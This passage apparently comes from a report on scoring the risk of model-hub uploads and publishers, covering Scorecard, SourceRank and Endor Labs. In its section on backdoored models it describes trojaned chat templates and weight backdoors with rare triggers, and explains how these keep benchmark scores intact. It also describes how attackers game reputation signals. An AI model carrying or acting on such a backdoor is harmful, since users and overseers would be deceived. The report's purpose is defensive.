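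If the publisher replaces the weights after the check, the badge no longer describes the model on the hub. To prevent this, it makes more sense to tie the badge to the hashes of the files that affect the model's answers: the weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template and custom code. Tying it to the whole revision would also work, but the publisher would then lose the badge for correcting a spelling mistake on the card. The template is easy to overlook because, as Düzgün notes, Safetensors models keep it in a separate file. Mir2k's attack began with a change of template, so a badge tied only to a Safetensors model's weights would have remained after that change.

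The simplest deception is to upload a copy of somebody else's good model and claim the credit. Rerunning the benchmarks won't reveal this, because all the scores will reproduce. The hub can detect an exact copy by comparing file hashes, but even a tiny change to the weights changes the hash, and then the hub has to compare the weights directly. Honest fine-tuned models also resemble the models they were built from, so a close match isn't evidence of theft if the model card credits the original.

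### Backdoored models with honest scores

The main objection to using benchmark checks in a risk score is that a dangerous model's reported scores can be accurate. Mir2k's files contained working models, and until the attacker changed the templates, the trojan should not have affected benchmark results.

A backdoor in the weights is just as hard to notice in a total score. Suppose a model gives a sabotaged answer only after a phrase that appears in one question out of 10,000. The phrase would appear about once in MMLU-Pro, and a wrong answer there would lower the score by less than 0.01 points. Two honest runs can differ by much more than that. Running more benchmarks would help only if one of them contained the phrase often.

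Reading the benchmark answers can reveal a trigger that uses common words. Many benchmark questions contain "What is", the phrase that triggered some of the hostile templates. If the test software used the template from the file, some answers might have contained attempts to run the attacker's script. A hub should therefore keep the full outputs of its reruns and search them for commands and web addresses, as well as grading them.

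Benchmark checks are still useful against careless attackers and dishonest advertising. They expose empty repositories, misleadingly named models and large exaggerations, and the first two checks require almost no resources. Attackers can adapt by attaching malware to a copy of a working model, as Mir2k did, so a hub should never relax its malware scanning for a publisher whose scores can be reproduced. The badge would also be clearer if it read "score verified" instead of "verified".

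## Combining the signals into a risk score

A hub like Hugging Face gets roughly 2,500 new models a day. To decide which ones people should review first, it has to combine everything it knows about each upload and its publisher into one number.

### Why likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied

If the signals are independent, the calculation extends the rule for a single signal:

odds after all signals = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

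Each LR is the likelihood ratio for one signal. However, most facts about a publisher overlap. Suppose 90% of malicious uploads and 5% of honest ones come from accounts less than a week old, a ratio of 18. Suppose also that 90% of malicious uploads and 30% of honest ones come from accounts with fewer than five followers, a ratio of 3, and that the percentages are the same for accounts with no earlier model. Multiplying the three ratios gives 162.

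But nearly every week-old account has few followers and no earlier model, whoever owns it. If all of them do, the three signals appear together exactly as often as a young account does, and the true ratio is still 18. Ali and Case's spring scan found one real-world attack in 52,500 new uploads. At that base rate, the inflated ratio implies a 1 in 325 chance that a flagged upload is an attack, while the correct ratio implies 1 in 2,900. Adding a missing verification badge as a fourth signal would inflate the ratio little further, but only because a missing badge is almost worthless as evidence.

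To avoid double counting, the hub should measure each new signal only among publishers who already show the earlier ones. Among week-old accounts, having few followers is about as common for malicious publishers as for legitimate ones (a ratio of about 1), so it adds nothing to the score. An instruction to run a script that the original model doesn't need may still be much more common among the malicious accounts, in which case it raises the score.

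### Checklists, fitted models and overriding rules

The simplest practical score is a points checklist. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If each doubling of the odds is worth one point, a ratio of 18 is worth about four points and a ratio of 3 about one and a half. People usually choose the points by judgement instead. A checklist is easy to explain, but it double counts related signals unless its designer caps their combined points.

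A fitted model can set the weights from data. Logistic regression, the standard method, uses the formula

log odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where each *x* is 1 if the signal is present and 0 if it isn't. Software chooses the weights *b* that best separate known malicious cases from known honest ones, and overlapping signals end up sharing the credit. The difficulty is finding enough malicious cases. A common rule of thumb asks for ten per signal, so a score with ten signals needs about 100, and Ali and Case found only four samples of real-world malware in their two runs.

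Ali and Case describe another method, a tool called DynaHug that trains only on harmless models. It learns which system calls those models make and flags other models that behave differently. DynaHug works only on PyTorch pickle files and needs a separate classifier for each type of task. The same approach would mostly flag honest but unusual publishers, such as a hobbyist who uploads 300 models in one night.

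Some findings are too serious to average with anything else. *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Jiang, 2025) shows the security company Socket's scores for a model containing code that reads a system file when the model loads. The model got the maximum of 1 for licence, maintenance, quality and vulnerabilities, and 0 for supply-chain risk. Its overall score was 0, whereas a plain average would have been 0.8.

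*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a weighted average for skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Its four inputs are provenance, behaviour, community use and past incidents, each scored from 0 to 1. With equal weights, a signed, popular skill with a clean record would still score 0.75 after an analysis found a critical violation. Two of the inputs also depend on age, although the paper calls all four orthogonal. A brand-new skill scores 0 for community use and 1 for its clean record, because there has been no time for incidents to occur.

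Rules that override the score work best for evidence in the files, such as confirmed malware. If a hub let a new account override the other signals, it would rate every new publisher as high risk.

### OpenSSF Scorecard

Software developers have used automated scores for longer than model hubs have. OpenSSF, a security foundation within the Linux Foundation, runs Scorecard, a tool that rates how carefully an open-source project works. Each of its 18 standard checks gives 0 to 10 points, and the total is an average weighted by risk:

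| Risk level | Weight | What the checks look for |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | No dangerous patterns in automated workflows |
| High | 7.5 | Protected branches, code review, recent maintenance, signed releases, restricted access tokens, a tool for updating dependencies, no compiled files in the source, no unfixed vulnerabilities |
| Medium | 5 | Pinned dependencies, packaging, static code analysis, fuzzing (testing with random inputs), a security policy |
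| Low | 2.5 | Automated tests, a licence, a best-practices badge, contributors from at least two organisations |

The average excludes inconclusive checks. In OpenSSF's sample report, seven high-risk checks earn a total of 50 points, four medium-risk checks earn 8 and two low-risk checks earn none. The overall score should be (50 × 7.5 + 8 × 5) / (7 × 7.5 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 2.5), or 5.4. The sample shows 7.9, probably because it mixes output from different versions of the tool. OpenSSF warns that projects can reach the same score in many ways, so the score doesn't show what any one project does.

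Studies disagree on whether a high total score is associated with safer software. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,422 npm and PyPI packages with reported vulnerabilities. The individual checks explained at most 12% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities, and each extra point in the total score was associated with 0.5 more vulnerabilities. The researchers suspected that popularity explained the increase, since people test and attack widely used packages more often. *DCI* (2026), which proposes a trust index for software dependencies, repeats that explanation.

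*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), a larger study, found the reverse: packages with higher total Scorecard scores had fewer open vulnerabilities. It analysed 146,951 npm packages, included vulnerabilities in their dependencies, and adjusted for downloads, age and size. The individual checks explained 38% of the variation. Part of the link with the total score may come from how it is calculated, because one of Scorecard's checks deducts points for unfixed vulnerabilities.

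Scorecard's checks also overlap. In the 2022 data, the checks for pinned dependencies and restricted tokens had a correlation of 0.84, partly because both examined the same workflow files. Other checks barely distinguish one project from another. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites an analysis in which 75.9% of PyPI packages scored zero for maintenance. Even if every malicious package scored zero too, a zero would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.3.

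A vulnerability is usually an honest mistake, so neither study shows whether Scorecard can identify an attacker.

### A popularity score tested on malware

*SourceBroken* (Montaruli, Ponta and colleagues, 2025) tested a different score, SourceRank, on malicious software packages. SourceRank, from the website Libraries.io, adds up 18 measures of a package's quality and popularity. A package gains a point for having a README file and another for being at least six months old. It gains further points for stars, contributors and other packages that depend on it, and loses five if the registry has removed it.

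The researchers measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged packages that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious packages flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

SourceRank achieved an F1 of 94.5% on an established benchmark of PyPI packages, about half of them malicious. On 48,666 packages collected as they appeared on PyPI in late 2024, 210 of them malicious, its F1 fell to 3.66% with the same threshold. The best possible threshold raised it only to 14.87%.

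The main cause was the five-point penalty for removal. PyPI had already removed the malicious packages in the benchmark, so they had all lost the points. In the new data, Libraries.io had recorded the removal of only six of the 210 after five months. Applying the penalty by hand raised F1 to 80%, but the packages it helped identify could no longer be downloaded.

Fifteen of the 210 packages also listed a popular project's repository address as their own, and Libraries.io did not check it. The address affects five of the 18 measures, including stars and contributors. These packages had an average score of 10, compared with 7.75 for legitimate packages.

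### Scores for AI models

Endor Labs, a security company, scores Hugging Face models on popularity, activity, operations and security. AI News (2024) reported the launch of these scores in October 2024. Downloads, likes and use in Spaces raise a model's score, as do a linked paper, a linked GitHub repository and publication by a large company. The score falls if the model was created recently, uses custom code or pickle files, or has an author name similar to a popular provider's. The final score is a weighted sum, but Endor Labs doesn't give the weights.

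Endor Labs avoids some double counting. For example, a model with pickle files under several file extensions loses points only once. Endor Labs describes no such rule for popularity, although downloads, likes and use in Spaces tend to rise together. The fake OpenAI release from May would have gained points for its downloads and likes, and perhaps for the link to OpenAI's PDF, but lost points for its age and Python code. Without the scoring weights, outsiders can't tell whether the gains would have outweighed the losses.

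Koi's risk score includes a publisher's reputation across several marketplaces, such as those for browser extensions and software packages. This could expose an attacker who moves to Hugging Face after gaining a bad reputation elsewhere, if Koi can link the accounts. The company advertises that its policies block 70% of marketplace risk but doesn't explain what the figure measures.

Other scores with similar names mostly rate the model's own behaviour. The security company Snyk rates models from 0 to 1,000 on how easily attacks on them succeed and how much damage those attacks could do (Cupovic, 2026, *New model risk scoring for AI models in Evo*). The Cloud Security Alliance's RiskRubric, which covered just over 40 models at its launch in 2025, originally gave reputation 5% of the total score. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) announced a cut in that weight to zero, because the category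 had mixed up a vendor's track record with a model's behaviour.

These four scores and Socket's appear to have no published accuracy figures, so a buyer can't tell how many malicious models each one catches or how many honest publishers it marks down.

### Four publishers

This example shows how a checklist that looks reasonable can fail. The weights are illustrative, and any upload with a total score of five or more goes to a human reviewer.

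An honest laboratory has just released its first model, which needs custom code. An impersonator has copied a famous model's name and card, added a malicious script, and bought likes and downloads. A new owner has registered a name that a defunct company used for years and uploaded a model with malicious custom code. A re-uploader has converted other people's models honestly since 2023.

| Signal | Points | Laboratory | Impersonator | New owner | Re-uploader |
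|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account under 30 days old | +3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer than three earlier models | +2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No verified badge | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model name matches a popular one | +2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Custom code or a script to run | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| More than 500 likes | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| More than 10,000 downloads | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Total** | | **8** | **4** | **3** | **0** |

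The checklist flags only the honest laboratory. It correctly passes the re-uploader but misses both attackers. It misses the new owner because the hub looked up the history by account name, so the defunct company's record counted in the attacker's favour.

Four changes repair the result, applied one after another:

| Change | Laboratory | Impersonator | New owner | Re-uploader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
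| Original rule | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Give no credit for likes or downloads | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Look up history by permanent account ID | 8 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Merge age, earlier models and badge into one signal worth 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Remove those 3 points if the laboratory proves the account is its own | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The last change needs care because the defunct company's website may still link to its old address on the hub, which now belongs to the attacker. Instead of relying on that link, the hub should issue a new code to the account and ask the publisher to post it on the organisation's website. An attacker who has also bought the expired domain could still pass this test, so the hub should check when the domain last changed owners.

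The repaired rule fits these four publishers because somebody adjusted it to fit them. An attacker who took over the re-uploader's account would also score 2.

### What each signal costs to fake

The signals differ in how much they show and in how easily an attacker can fake a good sign or avoid a bad one:

| Signal | What it indicates | Strength of evidence | Cost and time to fake or avoid | Who can observe it |
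|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Time since registration | Weak | Months of waiting, or a stolen account | Hub, and users where the date is public |
| Steady publishing | A working publisher | Weak to moderate | Months of routine uploads, which agents can make cheaper | Anyone |
| Verified badge | Link to a web domain | Strong if the user knows the domain | A few dollars and a staff review for an unknown domain | Anyone |
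| Name or card copied from a laboratory | Possible impersonation | Moderate | Free to avoid, but the attacker loses the disguise | Anyone |
| Old name with a new account ID | Change of owner | Strong for the change, weak for malice | Hard to hide from the hub | Hub, and sometimes users |
| Download total | Requests for files | Very weak | Hours with one machine | Anyone |
| Download concentration | Reliance on one model, week or user | Almost none | Automated requests | Anyone for models, hub for users |
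| Likes and followers | Attention | Weak | Hundreds of accounts, within a day | Anyone |
| Shared logins or malicious code | Common control | Strong | Separate infrastructure for every account | Hub for logins, anyone for code |
| Weights that don't match the card | A false description | Strong | Minutes, by attaching malware to a real model | Anyone |
| Reproduced benchmark score | An accurate claim | Strong for the score, almost none for safety | Minutes, by copying a good model | Anyone with enough computing power |

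Much of the evidence that is hardest to fake is visible only to the hub, so outside companies have to rely more on public counts, which are among the easiest to fake.

### Publishing or hiding the formula

Attackers will change their behaviour if a score works. For the signal with a ratio of 18, 90% of malicious uploads and 5% of honest ones come from week-old accounts. If two-thirds of those attackers let their accounts age before uploading, the 90% drops to 30% and the ratio to 6. An older account also becomes less reassuring. Before the change, 10% of malicious uploads and 95% of honest ones came from older accounts, a ratio of about 0.1. Afterwards the ratio is 70 divided by 95, or 0.74, which is hardly any evidence of honesty. The hub therefore has to keep remeasuring its signals.

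An attacker who knows the score's weights and threshold can raise whichever measures are easiest to change until the upload passes, which is the argument for keeping the formula secret. But if the formula is public, publishers can find mistakes in their own scores and researchers can test it for bias. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. SourceRank has no proper documentation, and its web page leaves out five of the 18 measures, but Montaruli and colleagues got all 18 from the site's data service. If a model hub displayed its scores, attackers could upload harmless test models from disposable accounts and see how the scores changed.

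A hub can publish the types of signal it uses, its error rates and how to appeal, while keeping the exact threshold and its methods for linking accounts private. It can also check some low-scoring uploads at random. If it checked 10% of them and always caught the malware, an attacker with 31 repositories, as in the qwen2-tiny campaign, would have a 4% chance of getting them all through. An attacker with a single upload would have a 90% chance, so random checks work best against large campaigns.

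### Blocking, warning or scanning more deeply

A risk score can be accurate enough for one use and far too inaccurate for another. A rule that flags 5% of harmless uploads would flag about 125 of them a day. Blocking them would stop legitimate releases, and if the hub put a warning on each, users would soon learn to ignore the warnings. But the hub could use the score to choose which models to test. One copy of ModelShield could test all 125 in about 37 minutes, and most of the publishers would never notice.

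ModelShield can test every new upload, so the score is more useful for deciding which models get the checks a hub can't do for all of them, such as having a person read the custom code or running the model for hours on an isolated machine. Companies that download models can likewise run those from unfamiliar publishers without network access or stored passwords.

Blocking should require confirmed malware or an impersonation that staff have checked. Warnings are more useful if they give a fact the user can act on. "This account is two days old and has no confirmed link to OpenAI" is better than "high risk" because the user can check it and it doesn't accuse anyone.

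Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face marks a model "Safe" if its scanners find nothing. Users could easily mistake that label for a guarantee, and a green badge for a low risk score would invite the same mistake.

### Newcomers, appeals and new revisions

Small publishers tend to do badly in scores designed around large organisations. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports a median Scorecard total of 2.9 for 5,937 research software repositories, compared with 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large and established organisation. Some of Scorecard's checks, such as the one for contributors from two organisations, are hard for a lone researcher to pass.

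On a model hub, a public score could make a new publisher's disadvantage permanent. If users avoid the publisher because its score is low, it gets fewer downloads and likes, which keeps the score low. Users already favor well-known publishers. Most of the 12 practitioners whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed adapted existing models for their own tasks, and they commonly chose models from companies such as Google and Meta.

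A hub can reduce the unfairness by separating missing evidence from bad evidence. Scorecard does this by recording −1 for a check it couldn't assess and 0 for one the project failed. RiskRubric's new version adds a confidence index based on how many independent scanners contributed to a score. A hub could then label a publisher with one model "little evidence" instead of "high risk". But ignoring missing evidence would reward attackers who leave fields blank, so a hub should still scan uploads that lack it.

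Publishers also need a way to correct errors in their scores. Schrock and Kaul, from Google's open-source security team, admitted that it is hard for Scorecard to detect everything accurately across more than 1.2 million repositories. They introduced annotations, which let a project's maintainers explain why a result is wrong, and Scorecard can display these explanations beside the results.

If a model hub's risk score has consequences for publishers, the hub should tell them which facts counted against them and have someone who didn't make the original decision review any objection. A publisher could then show, for instance, that two accounts the hub had linked belong to different students at one university. Attackers can appeal too, so a successful appeal should correct the disputed fact without exempting the files from scanning.

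A correct score can go out of date within minutes. Socket ties each result to the hash of one revision, and Koi updates its scores when software changes. A hub could keep one slowly changing result for the publisher's record and another for the current files. Any change to the weights, code or chat template would invalidate the second result until a new scan finished.

A change of owner or a login from an unfamiliar system should also trigger a review of the publisher's record. The hub needs to repeat some scans even when nothing has changed, because a script like the one in the fake OpenAI release can fetch a different program from an outside server at any time.

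### How to test a score

A fair test of the score starts with publishers whom analysts have confirmed as malicious, and counts each attacker once. The 31 repositories in the qwen2-tiny campaign came from one attacker. If a tester used some of them to set the weights and others to check the score, the score could look excellent merely because the weights fitted that attacker's habits.

The tester should set the weights on earlier cases and test them on later ones, because a random split would allow weights based on November's attacks to be tested on October's. The tester must also use each signal's value from when the model went online. Using a follower count recorded after the hub suspended the account would repeat SourceRank's mistake with removed packages.

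Overall accuracy is a useless measure when attacks are so rare. With two samples of real-world malware in 105,000 uploads, a score that never flagged anything would be 99.998% accurate. A better measure is precision at *k*, the share of the *k* highest-scoring uploads that are malicious, where *k* is the number reviewers can handle.

Suppose that 75,000 models arrive in a month, eight of them malicious, and that reviewers can examine 600. If six of the eight are among the 600 highest-scoring models, precision is only 1%, but the reviewers catch 75% of the attacks. Choosing 600 models at random would catch 0.064 on average, so reviewers catch about 94 times as many by using the score. The hub should also report how many honest newcomers it flagged, because a score can perform well overall and still flag many of them.

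Testers must also examine a random sample of low-scoring uploads. Otherwise they will find malware only in uploads that the score flagged, and the score will seem to miss nothing.

There is not enough public data for such a test. Even if a score caught all four of Ali and Case's real-world samples, its true catch rate could be as low as 47%, because a score with that rate would catch all four about one time in 20. Nobody seems to have published a larger set of malicious model publishers with their account ages, followers and earlier uploads at the time of each attack. Comparable figures for honest publishers are missing too. Hugging Face could supply much of this from its logs with the names removed. The data would still omit undetected attackers, and it would need separate labels for malware, harmful model behaviour and inflated benchmark scores.
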